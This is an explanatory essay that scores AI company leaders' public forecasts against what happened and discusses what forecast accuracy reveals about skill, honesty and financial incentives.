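A forecast can be tested like a promise, although a wrong forecast breaks no obligation. Altman's wording below comes from Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), an unsigned website.

| Leader | Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
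| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" | Agents arrived, but most companies changed little that year |
| Mark Zuckerberg | January 2025 | Llama and open models could well become the most advanced that year | Wrong: Llama 4 disappointed |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | True at Anthropic by October, by his account, but not across the industry |
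| Demis Hassabis | March 2025 | AI would match human abilities in five to ten years | Not due until 2030 at the earliest |

Most of these leaders expected AI advances sooner than they came, a mistake few other people made. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months.

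Forecasts that proved too slow often missed by much more than those that proved too fast. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed that by July. Todd also published his own misses, including a prediction that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

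Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 did better. Epoch AI checked their median forecasts and found them mostly close. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the result on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. People who follow AI closely can evidently forecast results on specific tests well a year ahead. Their forecasts seem to go wrong over longer periods, or on questions about what AI will never be able to do.

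Leaders' forecasts were more accurate about the technology than about its wider effects. Todd found that most forecasters correctly expected little change so far in employment or economic output. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026, though the period he gave runs until 2030.

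### Forecasting skill, honesty and money

Good scores over 18 months are only modest evidence of skill. Nearly all these forecasts depend on how fast AI improves, so a person who always expects rapid progress will get most of them right in a fast period and most of them wrong in a slow one. People who expect slow progress seldom start frontier laboratories. Leaders also protect themselves with words like "may" and "could". If Altman had given a 70% chance that agents would change companies' output in 2025, and had put probabilities on many other forecasts, outsiders could have scored him as they can score a superforecaster.

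The accuracy of a forecast also doesn't reliably show whether the leader who made it was honest. A leader who lied to investors by predicting fast progress while privately expecting it to be slow would now look prescient, while one who sincerely predicted too much would seem to have exaggerated to win business.

Optimistic forecasts help leaders raise money, and frightening ones can too. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what leaders gain by warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. Investors can take such a warning as a sign that the technology is powerful, and lawmakers can take it as a sign of whom to consult. But Amodei and Altman both worried about AI in public long before they had much to sell, so money probably isn't the only reason for their warnings.

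A leader's spending is better evidence of what he believes than his predictions on a podcast. It would be strange for someone who expected progress to stall to make compute commitments as large as Anthropic's. Forecasts in the company's prospectus also carry more legal risk than the same forecasts in an interview, because the American law that protects companies from many lawsuits over mistaken forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

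Repeated errors in one direction are informative too, because a sincere forecaster should adjust after missing several times. In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. Within weeks the company raised over $2 billion from investors, but it had no self-driving taxis on the road in 2020. Musk had been promising self-driving cars within a year or two since the mid-2010s, and he kept doing so afterwards. He may have believed it each time, but anyone deciding how much to trust his dates for AI should allow for far more than Todd's 18 months.
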